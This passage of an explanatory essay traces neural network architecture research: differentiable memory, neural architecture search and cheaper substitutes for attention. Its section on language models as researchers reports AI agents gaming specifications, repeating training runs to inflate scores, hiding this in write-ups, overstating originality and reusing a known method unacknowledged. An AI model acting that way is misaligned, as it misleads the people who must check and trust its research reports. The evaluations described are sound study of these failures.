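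The DNC had similar trouble. Franke, Niehues and Waibel (2018), in *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering*, found that some of their DNCs learned a task and others did not, depending only on the random starting values. In the failed runs, the memory had almost no influence on the answers. Franke and colleagues suspected that the controller learned to rely on its direct connection to the output while the memory still returned noise. The average result was therefore much worse than the published best. *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness* (2019) gives mean bAbI error rates of about 17% for the standard design and 9.5% for its best modification.

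These faults were fixed in 2018 and 2019, after the transformer had appeared. Speed was a more basic obstacle. Franke and colleagues found that training took four times as long per example as with an LSTM and used more than twice the memory. Much of the extra memory went to the table of links, which has N² entries for N rows. Graves and colleagues had already shown how to shrink the table by keeping only the largest entries. But each step still depends on what the previous step read and wrote, so a computer has to process a text in order, which a transformer avoids during training. Better code would not remove this difference, though it might have helped capsules.

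The DNC's successes were also hard to carry over to real text. The bAbI puzzles use only 156 different words, and the Nature paper described its own tasks as "relatively small-scale". Franke and colleagues reported unsatisfactory results when they applied the DNC to new question-answering tasks. They also found that on bAbI the DNC searched by content and made little use of the table of links. Removing that table cut memory use by 30% to 70%. With this and other changes, they lowered the DNC's error rate by 80%.

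Simpler models were strong competitors even on bAbI. The earlier system with an error rate of 7.5% used attention to read stored sentences but did not rewrite them. The DNC's best run beat it, but the DNC's average error rate was much higher. The comparison is uneven because 7.5% was also a best result, and the older system received whole sentences while the DNC had to process single words. By 2019, researchers improving the DNC acknowledged that other designs, including a variant of the transformer, held the best results. The original transformer had also set a record on translation, a task with clear practical value. Neither of the models in Barnett's catalogue, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, has a rewritable memory like the DNC's.

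### Did the idea survive as attention?

The neural Turing machine's search by content closely resembles attention, so it could be counted as a success under another name. Both compare one vector with many others, apply softmax and return a weighted average. If all queries and keys in a transformer have the same length ℓ, the dot product of a query and a key is ℓ² times their cosine similarity. Attention then gives the same weights as a neural Turing machine with key strength β = ℓ²/√d, where d is the dimension of the keys. However, a transformer averages a separate list of values, while a neural Turing machine averages the same rows it searches.

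The neural Turing machine and the transformer could share this mathematics because both drew on the same earlier work, so the resemblance does not show that one led to the other. In 2014, Graves and colleagues cited as a precursor the attention mechanism that Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio had used for translation. They also related their search by content to Hopfield networks, a memory model from 1982. Translation was later the task on which Vaswani and colleagues first demonstrated the transformer.

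The distinctive parts of the neural Turing machine and the DNC were learned erasing, shifting, the release of memory rows and the links between writes. A standard transformer has none of these. It adds a key and a value for each new position and does not edit them later. The older models' mechanisms mattered on algorithmic puzzles and much less on questions about text. Graves and colleagues found that moving by position was essential for some of the generalisation to longer sequences.

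The publicity around neural Turing machines may have had a looser influence by making attention more familiar. Researchers had connected the two ideas before the transformer existed. In a 2016 tutorial, Olah and Carter presented them as two of four promising extensions of recurrent networks that relied on the same trick, and guessed that these extended networks would be important in the coming years. But of the four, only attention became central to language models, and it did so in the transformer, which dropped the recurrent network.

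Part of a failed method can remain in use within later systems, but showing this requires a record of someone adopting a part that the method introduced. Hyper-connections have such a record, because DeepSeek's engineers started from the plain form and documented how they changed it. The evidence here does not show the same for the neural Turing machine, because the part most likely to qualify, search by content, is older than the method.

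### The return of trainable memory

*Titans* (2025), by the Google researchers Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, revived the aim of giving networks a memory they can rewrite, but used a different mechanism. It combines attention over a limited stretch of text with a long-term memory that is itself a small neural network. Titans stores information in the parameters of this memory network, which continue to change while the model reads, whereas a neural Turing machine writes to a table and its parameters stay fixed after training.

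The model computes a key and a value for each new piece of text, and the memory network predicts the value from the key. The larger its error, or "surprise", the more its parameters change. A decay factor gradually removes old information, much as erasing does in a neural Turing machine. The memory stays the same size however long the text is, as it does in linear attention, a substitute for full attention that requires less computation. Behrouz and colleagues reported that the design could handle more than two million tokens (words and word fragments).

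As with the neural Turing machine, outsiders had to work without official code. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the model at small scale, guessing several details that the original description left unclear. On a task of filling in missing words, their version was 5.51% accurate with the memory and 5.23% without it, compared with 5.58% for an ordinary transformer with the same training budget. On film recommendations, the memory raised a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, just short of the 0.45 of an established transformer model. The memory thus made up for most of what the model lost by processing its input in short chunks, but gave no clear gain over full attention.

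Di Nepi and colleagues also froze the rest of the trained model and let only the memory keep learning from new text. Accuracy barely moved over 50 passes through the data and then slowly declined. They suggest that the frozen parts may no longer have matched the changing memory. Their main experiments used sequences of 128 to 512 tokens, far too short to test the advantage claimed in *Titans* for very long texts. They also do not identify any leading model that uses the design, though outsiders could not rule out its use in models whose developers keep the architecture secret. As of October 2025, this evidence suggested that trainable memory was useful in small models but did not settle its value at the frontier.

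## Neural architecture search

People designed capsule networks and neural Turing machines by hand. In neural architecture search, software proposes designs, tests them and uses the results to propose better ones. If that worked well, it could speed up the invention of every other kind of network.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, presented the idea under the name AutoML at the company's developer conference in May 2017. ScienceAlert (2017) quoted him calling the candidate designs "little baby neural nets" and described the approach as "teaching AI to teach itself". Futurism's *Google's AutoML* (2017) reported that his team had joked about achieving "AI inception". In Google's *Making AI work for everyone*, Pichai wrote that only a small community had the expertise to design neural networks. He hoped AutoML would let hundreds of thousands of developers do it within three to five years.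 MIT Technology Review's *Why Google's CEO Is Excited About Automating Artificial Intelligence* presented the project as one answer to the shortage of machine learning experts.

Google's *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture* (2017) made the narrower claim that, on two standard datasets, the company's software matched the accuracy of the best models designed by experts, "including some on our own team".

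### Trial and error on 800 GPUs

AutoML grew out of *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016). The program described in the paper chose designs from a search space, the set of all designs it could propose. For each layer of a convolutional network, it picked the height, width and number of pattern-detecting filters from short lists, and decided which earlier layers would feed into that layer.

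A small recurrent network called the controller makes these choices one at a time. It gives each option a probability that depends on the choices so far, and the program samples a design from these probabilities. It then trains a network with that design and measures its accuracy on held-out images. The controller improves by reinforcement learning, meaning that it becomes more likely to repeat choices that earned a high reward. Its parameters move in this direction:

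(1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | earlier choices) · (Rₖ − b)

Here m is the number of designs in a batch, aₜ is the t-th choice in design k, Rₖ is that design's reward, and b is a running average of past rewards. The term ∇ log P is the change to the controller's parameters that makes a choice more likely. If b is 0.80, the update makes the choices in a design with a reward of 0.85 more likely and those in a design with a reward of 0.75 less likely.

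The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, gives the duration as two weeks, while a table in the 2018 ENAS paper gives 21 to 28 days. The total was therefore about 11,000 to 22,000 GPU-days.

The best design had an error rate of 4.47% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Zoph and Le then added 40 detectors to every layer by hand, which lowered the rate to 3.65%. They compared this with 3.74% for a hand-designed network called DenseNet, but a newer version of DenseNet in the same table, also designed by hand, had reached 3.46% with fewer parameters.

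The controller did better on Penn Treebank, a small collection of text for testing language models. It designed a replacement for the LSTM that reached a perplexity of 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier model. A perplexity of 60 means that a model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 60 equally likely words. In Google's translation system, the new design improved the standard quality score by 0.5 points, which Zoph and Le called "not huge".

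### Sharing parameters between designs

Most of the computation in neural architecture search went into training thousands of networks that were then discarded. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017) reduced the work by searching only for small modules, called cells, and stacking copies of them to form a network. The search that produced the resulting design, NASNet, still took three to four days on 450 GPUs.

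Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, introduced a much cheaper method, ENAS. It treats every possible design as a path through one large network that contains all the options. If two designs use the same operation in the same place, they use the same parameters for it, so the program need not train each design from scratch. ENAS alternates between two steps:

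1. Keep the controller fixed, sample designs from it, and train the shared parameters on the training data.
2. Keep the shared parameters fixed, and train the controller with the sampled designs' accuracy on held-out data as the reward.

At the end of the search, the program samples several designs, picks the one with the best score and trains it from scratch. ENAS found its cells for CIFAR-10 in less than half a day on one GPU, using less than a thousandth of the computation of NASNet's search. The resulting network had an error rate of 3.54%, compared with 3.41% for NASNet.

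*Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that shared parameters have to serve many designs at once, which keeps any one design from reaching its best performance during the search. The program may therefore rank the designs wrongly.

### Searching by gradient descent

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, removed the controller. A choice between operations is normally all or nothing, so there is no gradient to follow. DARTS instead runs all the candidate operations at every connection and mixes their outputs:

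ō(x) = Σₒ [exp(αₒ) / Σₚ exp(αₚ)] · o(x)

DARTS gives each operation o a score αₒ and uses softmax to turn the scores into weights. Gradient descent can adjust the scores gradually. When the search ends, DARTS keeps only the operations with the largest weights.

The program has to find good architecture scores α and good ordinary parameters w at the same time. It uses different data for each, which gives a problem with two levels:

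minimise L_val(w\*(α), α) over α, where w\*(α) minimises L_train(w, α) over w

L_train is the error on the training data and L_val the error on held-out data. DARTS looks for the architecture with the lowest error on held-out data after its parameters have been trained. Solving this exactly would mean training a network to completion before every small change in α. DARTS instead takes a single training step of size ξ and uses the result, w − ξ∇L_train(w, α), as an approximation of w\*(α). It then updates α, updates w, and repeats.

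Liu and colleagues got a lower error rate on CIFAR-10 when they fitted the architecture parameters α and the network weights w on separate data. This two-level version reached 2.76% after a search of four GPU-days, while fitting α and w together on all the data gave 3.56% with one procedure and 4.16% with another.

The designs performed less well on other data. On ImageNet, under a limit on computation suited to phones, a DARTS design had an error rate of 26.7%, compared with 26.3% for the hand-designed ShuffleNet. On WikiText-2, a different collection of text, a DARTS design had a perplexity of 69.6, compared with 66.0 for an LSTM.

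### Comparisons with random search

A search method is worth its complexity only if it beats random selection from the same search space. The early papers made this comparison, but with few random designs. Pham and colleagues trained one random pair of cells, which had an error rate of 6.77%, compared with 3.54% for their search method, ENAS. Liu and colleagues briefly trained 24 random designs and kept the best, which had an error rate of 3.29%.

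Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search about as much compute as DARTS. Their simpler version started training many random designs, repeatedly kept the best quarter and trained those four times as long. It tried more than 700 designs, and the one it selected averaged 3.03% error. The other version used parameter sharing from ENAS but picked every design at random. It reached 2.85%, compared with 2.78% when Li and Talwalkar ran DARTS themselves, a difference of seven images in 10,000.

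Luck affected these results too. Random search with shared parameters averaged 2.92% error over six complete runs, so DARTS kept a small lead on images. On Penn Treebank, random search reached a perplexity of 55.5 in one run and 56.5 in another, the first slightly better and the second worse than the 55.7 that Liu and colleagues had published for DARTS.

Short trials were also a poor guide to the final result. Li and Talwalkar took the best designs from four DARTS searches and trained each for longer. The one with the lowest error after 100 passes through the data had the highest after 600. They also checked 12 papers from leading conferences that introduced new search methods, and found that nobody could reproduce any exactly. All lacked the random seeds, and several also lacked the code.

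Two further studies reached similar conclusions. Sciuto and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (2020), found that leading methods did about as well on average as a random policy, and that parameter sharing distorted the ranking of designs. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, compared eight methods on five datasets with the average random design. They measured relative improvement:

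RI = 100 · (accuracy of the method − accuracy of random designs) / accuracy of random designs

If random designs in a search space average 97.0% accuracy, a method that reaches 97.2% has a relative improvement of only about 0.2%. Many of the methods did not clearly beat the random average, although Yang and colleagues still thought architecture search could revolutionise the field.

These comparisons show that much of the accuracy credited to the search had other causes, but guided search can still help. *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* (2020), another survey, cites studies in which random search was less efficient than guided methods. Zoph and Le had also found that their controller beat random search on Penn Treebank, in a search space with less human design built in.

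### What people had already put in

The DARTS search space contains about 10¹⁸ designs, but they differ only inside the cells. People had already chosen the seven operations, the number of cells, how the cells connect and where in the network the image shrinks. According to Yang and colleagues, Sciuto and colleagues found that experts had engineered the search spaces of DARTS, ENAS and a third method so well that any random design performed very well.

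An invented example shows the effect. Suppose the error rates in a narrow search space are spread evenly between 2.7% and 3.3%. A random pick averages 3.0%, so even a perfect search can improve on it by only 0.3 points. In a wide space, with rates spread evenly between 2.7% and 20.7%, a random pick averages 11.7% and a perfect search gains nine points. The best of n random picks has an expected error rate of

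lowest + (highest − lowest) / (n + 1)

For 24 picks, this gives about 2.72% in the narrow space and 3.42% in the wide one.

However many designs the space contains, each random pick has a 1% chance of being among the best 1%. The chance that at least one of n picks is among them is therefore 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 21% for 24 picks and 95% for 300. The early comparisons therefore made random search look weaker than it was.

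The training recipe also accounted for much of the improvement. CutOut, which blanks out a random square of each training image, lowered the error rates of NASNet and ENAS by more than the difference between any two of the search methods below. The figures come from Pham and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Li and Talwalkar.

| Design | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR-10 error without CutOut | With CutOut |
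|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet | 3.3 | 3.41% | 2.65% |
| ENAS | 4.6 | 3.54% | 2.89% |
| DARTS | 3.3 | not given | 2.76% |
| Random search, shared parameters | 4.3 | not given | 2.85% |
| Hand-designed network | 26.2 | 2.86% | 2.56% |

The hand-designed network had the lowest error rate, but it needed six to eight times as many parameters as the networks found by search. Search combined with well-designed cells therefore produced useful small networks.

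Better training of LSTMs also overtook the original result on text. In the comparison by Pham and colleagues, LSTM perplexity fell from 78.4 in 2014 to 57.3 in 2017, mainly through better ways of keeping the network from memorising its training text. The design that Zoph and Le's controller found reached 62.4, with more than twice as many parameters as the 2017 LSTM.

### Where search paid off

Search has worked best when the goal was a more efficient network. *MnasNet* (2018), by Tan, Chen and colleagues at Google, measured each candidate's speed on an actual phone and included it in the reward. The resulting network was 1.8 times as fast as the hand-designed MobileNetV2 and slightly more accurate. It is harder for a person to guess how long a particular chip will take to run an operation than to guess whether the operation will help accuracy.

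Tan and Le introduced EfficientNet in 2019. They used automated search to find a small network, then enlarged it with their own formula, which increased depth, width and image size together. The largest version reached 84.3% accuracy on ImageNet and was 8.4 times smaller and 6.1 times faster than the best earlier convolutional network. This was a real advance in image recognition, though the formula deserves part of the credit.

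NVIDIA applied architecture search to large language models in *Llama-Nemotron* (2025). Its engineers started from Llama 3.1, a transformer with 405 billion parameters. They trained more efficient substitutes for its layers, some without attention, and used software to choose a combination that met limits on speed and memory. The new model had 253 billion parameters, and further training restored the quality it had lost. The search made a strong model more efficient to run, but people had designed the original transformer.

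A smaller product of automated search may have reached leading models. Google's review of 2017 (Google, 2018) mentioned learning "effective activation functions automatically". Activation functions are the simple functions that a network applies to the numbers between its layers. The best known result was Swish, which multiplies a number by its sigmoid. Both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use it inside a larger component, but other researchers had already proposed the same function without a search, so the models might well contain it even if the search had never been done. Researchers have also used automated search to design whole transformer variants, one of which Narang and colleagues included in their re-test.

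By 2025, architecture search had produced useful savings but had not replaced human designers at the frontier. A regulator who took the 2017 headlines literally would have restricted it as a first step toward self-improving AI. Based on the evidence through 2025, that restriction would have been largely a false positive.

### Language models as researchers

DARTS could only choose among operations that people had listed. Language models have since made a broader search possible, because they can write new code, read the results and try something else.

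*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025) introduced ASI-Arch, a system in which language models proposed, programmed and tested new forms of linear attention. The system ran 1,773 experiments over 20,000 GPU-hours, and the paper described 106 of the resulting designs as state of the art. Its title compares the work to AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go. But the networks had at most a few hundred million parameters, so the results could not show whether the gains would hold in larger models.

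Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, uses language models to rewrite programs. An automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve sped up one operation used in training Google's leading Gemini models by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. At the rate Gundlach and colleagues use, training budgets grow by that much in less than three days. The speedup still saves money on every training run, and the method applies to any program that an automatic test can score reliably.

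But a reliable score is easy to exploit. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a 2026 experiment in which AI agents tried to reduce the time needed to train a network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was state of the art both at this task and at specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a task while missing its purpose.

### Epoch AI's test of independent discovery

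The research group Epoch AI tested whether a model could invent a training method from scratch (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access, and asked them to improve on a strong baseline for post-training, the stage that refines a language model after its initial training on text. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

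On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method slowed training considerably and seemed to copy earlier techniques. At equal training time, and without the parts that broke the spirit of the task, the method achieved 15%. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which made their results look better by chance, much as the best of many random designs looks better than the average one. Their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention its own. Both write-ups also presented their methods as more original than they were. Owen and Bye conclude that people would have to check all such research carefully, which reduces the benefit of automating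 it.

Newer models did better, but the test no longer measured the same thing. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and showed signs of remembering its details. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several poor results. Fable 5 did not match the original even when Epoch gave it the paper's text, so implementing an idea was an obstacle as well as finding one.

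Models can do some of this work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained Luna from a loosely worded request. It also relays a June statement by Anthropic that Claude could handle incremental work between major changes of approach. This is compatible with Epoch's result, because applying known methods is a different task from inventing one that beats a strong baseline.

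Owen and Bye judged in October 2026 that AI was far from automating AI research, but added that progress had been exceptionally fast. Their test covered a single human invention, and both companies have released stronger models since. In November, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reported that five models fell short of the target on a new set of 25 machine learning research tasks. But the evaluation group METR found that same month that abilities relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). As of early December 2026, Epoch's conclusion about independent discovery still holds for the models it tested, but it is weak evidence about the newest ones. A new test would need a human invention that those models have not already seen.

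## Cheaper substitutes for full attention

A transformer with full attention makes n² comparisons on a text of n positions. Researchers trying to reduce this computation had proposed so many substitutes by 2020 that a Google team published a survey of them that year. A few years later, most of this work looked like a failure, but by late 2026 several of the strongest open models used some form of it.

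### When attention becomes expensive

A transformer layer has two parts: attention, and a feed-forward part that processes each position separately. Suppose each position is a list of d numbers. Four tables of d² parameters produce the queries, keys, values and final output of attention, and the feed-forward part usually has another 8d² parameters. Each parameter costs one multiplication and one addition per position, which gives 24d² operations. The comparisons come on top of this. Multiplying one query with n keys takes 2nd operations, and averaging n values takes another 2nd. The cost of the comparisons relative to everything else is therefore

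4nd / 24d² = n / 6d

For a layer of width 4,096, this gives:

| Length of text (tokens) | Comparisons relative to everything else | Largest possible saving in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.08 | 1.08 times |
| 24,576 | 1 | 2 times |
| 131,072 | 5.3 | 6.3 times |
| 1,048,576 | 43 | 44 times |

The last column assumes that the substitute requires no computation. The figures also count comparisons with both earlier and later positions. A language model attends only to earlier positions, so the ratio halves if the software skips the later ones.

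GPT-3, the best-known language model of 2020, could process at most 2,048 tokens at once. At that length, even a substitute for attention that required no compute would have reduced the compute for a layer of width 4,096 by only 8%. That saving equals about three weeks of growth in training budgets at the rate Gundlach and colleagues use. GPT-3's layers were three times as wide, so its possible saving was even smaller. Developers therefore had little reason to accept any loss of quality in return.

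### Five kinds of substitute

The simplest approach is a sparse pattern, in which each position attends to only some of the others. In sliding-window attention, these are the most recent ones. A window of 1,024 tokens cuts the comparisons in a text of 131,072 tokens by a factor of 128. Information from further back can still reach a position over several layers, but only as part of what the positions in between pass on. GPT-3 alternated layers of full attention with sparse ones, so this approach reached a leading model early.

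Linformer (2020) uses low-rank projection. It multiplies the n keys by a learned table that blends them into a fixed number of rows, such as 256, and does the same with the values. Each query then needs 256 comparisons however long the text is. But every row is a mixture of many positions, so the model can no longer pick out a single word exactly. The blending also mixes later words into earlier ones, which makes the method awkward for a model that predicts the next word.

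Reformer (2020) uses a hash function to sort queries and keys into buckets so that similar ones probably land together, and attention compares only those in the same bucket. A query misses a matching key that falls into another bucket. If matching pairs share a bucket 80% of the time, one round of hashing misses 20% of them, and three independent rounds miss 0.8% but take three times as much computation.

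Linear attention, also called kernel attention, changes the formula itself. Softmax is what forces the model to compute every match separately, because it applies an exponential to each product of a query and a key. Linear attention replaces that exponential with a product φ(q) · φ(k), where φ is a simple function applied to the query and the key separately. Leaving out the division that makes the weights sum to 1, the output for all positions is then

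(φ(Q) φ(K)ᵀ) V = φ(Q) (φ(K)ᵀ V)

The two sides are equal because the product of three tables is the same whichever neighboring pair is multiplied first. The left side first builds an n × n table of matches, so its work grows with n², while the right side first builds a d × d table of numbers, so its work grows with n. In practice, attention runs in several parallel copies called heads, each with shorter queries and keys, often of length 128. With that length and 131,072 tokens, the right side needs about a thousand times fewer operations.

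A language model can build the small table one token at a time:

S(t) = S(t−1) + φ(k(t))ᵀ v(t)

This makes linear attention a kind of recurrent network, with S as its running summary. Unlike a neural Turing machine, it does not have to process the text in order during training, because sums can be computed in parallel.

State-space models, of which Mamba (2023) is the best known, come from the mathematics of control systems but end up in a similar place:

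h(t) = A(t) h(t−1) + B(t) x(t)

y(t) = C(t) h(t)

Here x is the input, h the state and y the output. A(t) determines how much of the old state is kept at each step. Keeping 99% leaves almost nothing after 1,000 tokens, while keeping 99.9% leaves about 37%. In Mamba, A, B and C depend on the current token, so the model can learn to keep a name in the state and ignore filler words.

### What a fixed-size memory loses

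Linear attention and state-space models compress all earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory. One linear attention head with keys and values of length 128 stores 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers. A full attention head with keys and values of the same length stores 256 numbers per token, so after 131,072 tokens it holds 2,048 times as much.

No design can completely avoid the limit on how much a fixed-size memory can hold. If each stored number has 16 bits and each token is a random choice among 65,536, then 16,384 numbers can hold at most 16,384 tokens. A model can store more ordinary text than this, because the text is more predictable and the model has many heads, but it still has to store details it can't guess from context, such as a phone number or a variable name in a long program.

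Errors begin well before the memory is full. Suppose each key is a pair of numbers and each value is a single number. The memory stores 5 under the key (1, 0) and 7 under (0, 1), and the query (1, 0) correctly returns 5. If the model then adds 10 under a third key, (0.6, 0.8), the same query returns 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 11, because the new key overlaps with (1, 0).

Later designs reduce this damage with the delta rule. Before writing a new value, the model reads what the memory already returns for its key and adds only the difference. For the third key, the memory already returns 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 7 = 8.6, so the model adds only 1.4. That key then returns exactly 10, and the query (1, 0) returns 5.84 instead of 11. *Titans* applied much the same principle to a memory that is itself a neural network. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) traces the line from DeltaNet, which uses this rule, through Gated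 DeltaNet, which can also forget, to Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). KDA controls forgetting more finely, according to *Kimi Linear*, the 2025 report that introduced it.

A second loss is that some forms of linear attention spread their weight more evenly across words, while softmax can put nearly all of it on one. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) gives this "attention dilution" as a reason linear attention has been adopted slowly, since tasks such as completing code depend on selecting the exact token. It adds that newer designs with learned forgetting recover some of the ability to concentrate weight.

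### Tests of the early methods

In 2020 Google researchers released Long Range Arena, a set of six tasks with inputs of 1,000 to 16,000 items, such as classifying documents letter by letter and images pixel by pixel. The ordinary transformer averaged 54.4%. Of ten variants designed to use less computation, only BigBird, which uses sparse attention, scored higher, at 55.0%. Several of the others looked promising because they were much faster and only a few points worse. In 2021 a state-space model called S4 scored over 80%. Yet state-space models of that period still trailed transformers on language, so a large lead on the benchmark was a poor guide to performance on the task that came to matter most.

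In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2023), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues tested how the performance of ten architectures changed with size. They trained over 100 models, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, on the same web text for the same number of steps, and then fine-tuned them on language tasks. Performer, a form of linear attention, was among the architectures that gained least from extra compute. The scores below are for SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks.

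| Approximate parameters | Transformer | Performer |
|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 56.9 | 48.8 |
| 60 million | 65.3 | 51.1 |
| 223 million | 74.0 | 53.4 |
| 739 million | 78.3 | 52.4 |

The gap grew from 8 points to 26. At the largest size, Performer needed only 4% fewer operations than the transformer and ran only 22% more training steps per second.

Other architectures that looked competitive when small also fell behind at larger sizes. The Evolved Transformer, which was found by automated search, beat the ordinary transformer by 0.9 points at the second size but trailed it by 3.5 at the third. Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it moves through the layers, came fairly close to the transformer on the training objective but scored 11 points lower on SuperGLUE at the largest size in the table. The ordinary transformer improved fastest with compute, though it was not always the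 best at a given size. Tay and colleagues advised caution about spending an expensive training run on an architecture that drastically changes attention.

This was good advice in 2023, but the evidence against linear attention was narrower than it looked. Tay and colleagues tested one version, at sizes up to 739 million parameters, in a network that reads a whole text before answering. They warned that their findings might not hold for efficient transformers in general and that some designs might have performed better with settings they hadn't tried.

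Recall tests gave a better idea of why these substitutes performed worse. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) compared attention with gated convolutions, another substitute that needs less computation, and attributed 82% of the difference in language-modelling performance to recall of information from earlier in the text. An attention model with 70 million parameters beat a gated-convolution model with 1.4 billion at this kind of recall. The results suggested that a model might need full attention for recall, but not in every layer.

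### FlashAttention

While these methods were designed to avoid comparisons, FlashAttention (2022) made the comparisons faster. A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster one next to its processing units. Standard software spent much of its time moving numbers, because it wrote the whole n × n table of matches to the main memory, read it back to apply softmax, and read it again to average the values. For 131,072 tokens and two bytes per number, the table takes 34 gigabytes for a single head.

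FlashAttention processes the table in blocks that fit into the fast memory and never stores it as a whole. Softmax seems to need all the matches at once, since it divides by their total, but a running total is enough. Suppose three words have matches of 2, 1 and 0, and the first two arrive in one block. The software adds their exponentials, 7.39 + 2.72 = 10.11, and keeps the sum of their values under these weights. The next block adds 1.00, which brings the total to 11.11. Dividing at the end gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the same as ordinary attention. (In practice the software also subtracts the largest match so far, which keeps the exponentials from overflowing.)

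With FlashAttention, GPT-2 trained about three times as fast as with a standard implementation on texts of about 1,000 tokens. Developers could adopt it without losing quality or having to test a new architecture. Many approximate methods reduced the number of operations but saved little time because, like the standard implementation, they spent much of it moving data.

FlashAttention removed much of the demand for substitutes at the text lengths people used then. The number of operations still grew with the square of the text's length, so the demand could return once texts became long enough.

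### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax was early to use linear attention at large scale. Its MiniMax-Text-01, from early 2025, used linear attention in most layers and full attention in the rest. In October 2025 the company released M2, which has 230 billion parameters and uses full attention in all 62 layers.

Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explained the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* On the benchmarks the company used while developing Text-01, the hybrid had looked as good as full attention. At larger scale, it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several pieces of information. MiniMax then built a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but nobody knew whether the test would still predict real performance in an even larger model. Finding out would also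 have taken a great deal of compute, which Sun called ironic for a technique meant to save compute.

Linear attention also had practical problems. In theory, it should need less compute than full attention beyond a few thousand tokens, but MiniMax found the software for it less mature and its memory more sensitive to rounding. It also complicates prefix caching, in which a service reuses its computations when two requests begin with the same text. With full attention, the service can reuse the stored keys and values up to the point where the texts diverge. Linear attention keeps only the latest sum, so the service has to save extra copies along the way. Sun thought all these problems could be solved.

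MiniMax published numbers for a different substitute. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes how the company tried to convert M2 to a mix of full and sliding-window layers, with further training on up to trillions of tokens:

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding several facts in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding several facts in 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
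| Finding the most common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating into a rare language with a grammar book as input | 44.8 | 27.2 |

After fine-tuning, the lower-compute model scored lower on repairing software, 50.2 against 54.7, but higher on one of two customer-service tests. The first two rows alone would have made it look just as good.

These results come from a model that had first been trained with full attention. Sun reported that patterns for retrieving earlier text form early in training and that later training can hardly change them, so a model trained with sliding windows from the start might do better. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), by contrast, found that sliding-window hybrids matched or beat full attention when given a learned "attention sink", which lets a head give little or no weight to any token. MiniMax had also tried sinks and did not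 think they explained its problem, so the two companies' results remain hard to reconcile.

MiniMax, the company behind M2, wrote that it was still working on efficient attention and expected linear and sparse attention to become worthwhile as texts grew longer. Many people nevertheless took M2 as proof that efficient attention was dead, according to *Trouble in LA LA Land* (Scholak, 2025). Scholak, whose team was building hybrids, objected that MiniMax had not claimed this.

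### Hybrids with linear attention

Other developers replaced most of their full-attention layers in the same months. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, used Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers and full attention in the fourth. *Kimi Linear*, published by the Chinese company Moonshot just after M2's release, claimed that its design was the first of this kind to beat full attention in fair comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. Its model had only 48 billion parameters, so the result did not settle the question MiniMax had raised about scale.

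Moonshot gave a partial answer in July 2026 with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 58 times as many. Of its 93 layers, 69 use KDA and 24 use full attention. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) compared seven hybrid models from 2026 and found that the median share of layers with access to the whole text was about a quarter. This similarity may come partly from developers copying one another, but it fits the recall results. A minority of full-attention layers retrieves exact details, and the other layers, which use less compute, handle the remaining processing.

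Moonshot also dealt with one of MiniMax's practical objections. Kimi (2026) acknowledges that KDA poses new problems for prefix caching, and Moonshot contributed software to solve them. In coding work, more than 90% of the input to the company's service is already in the cache.

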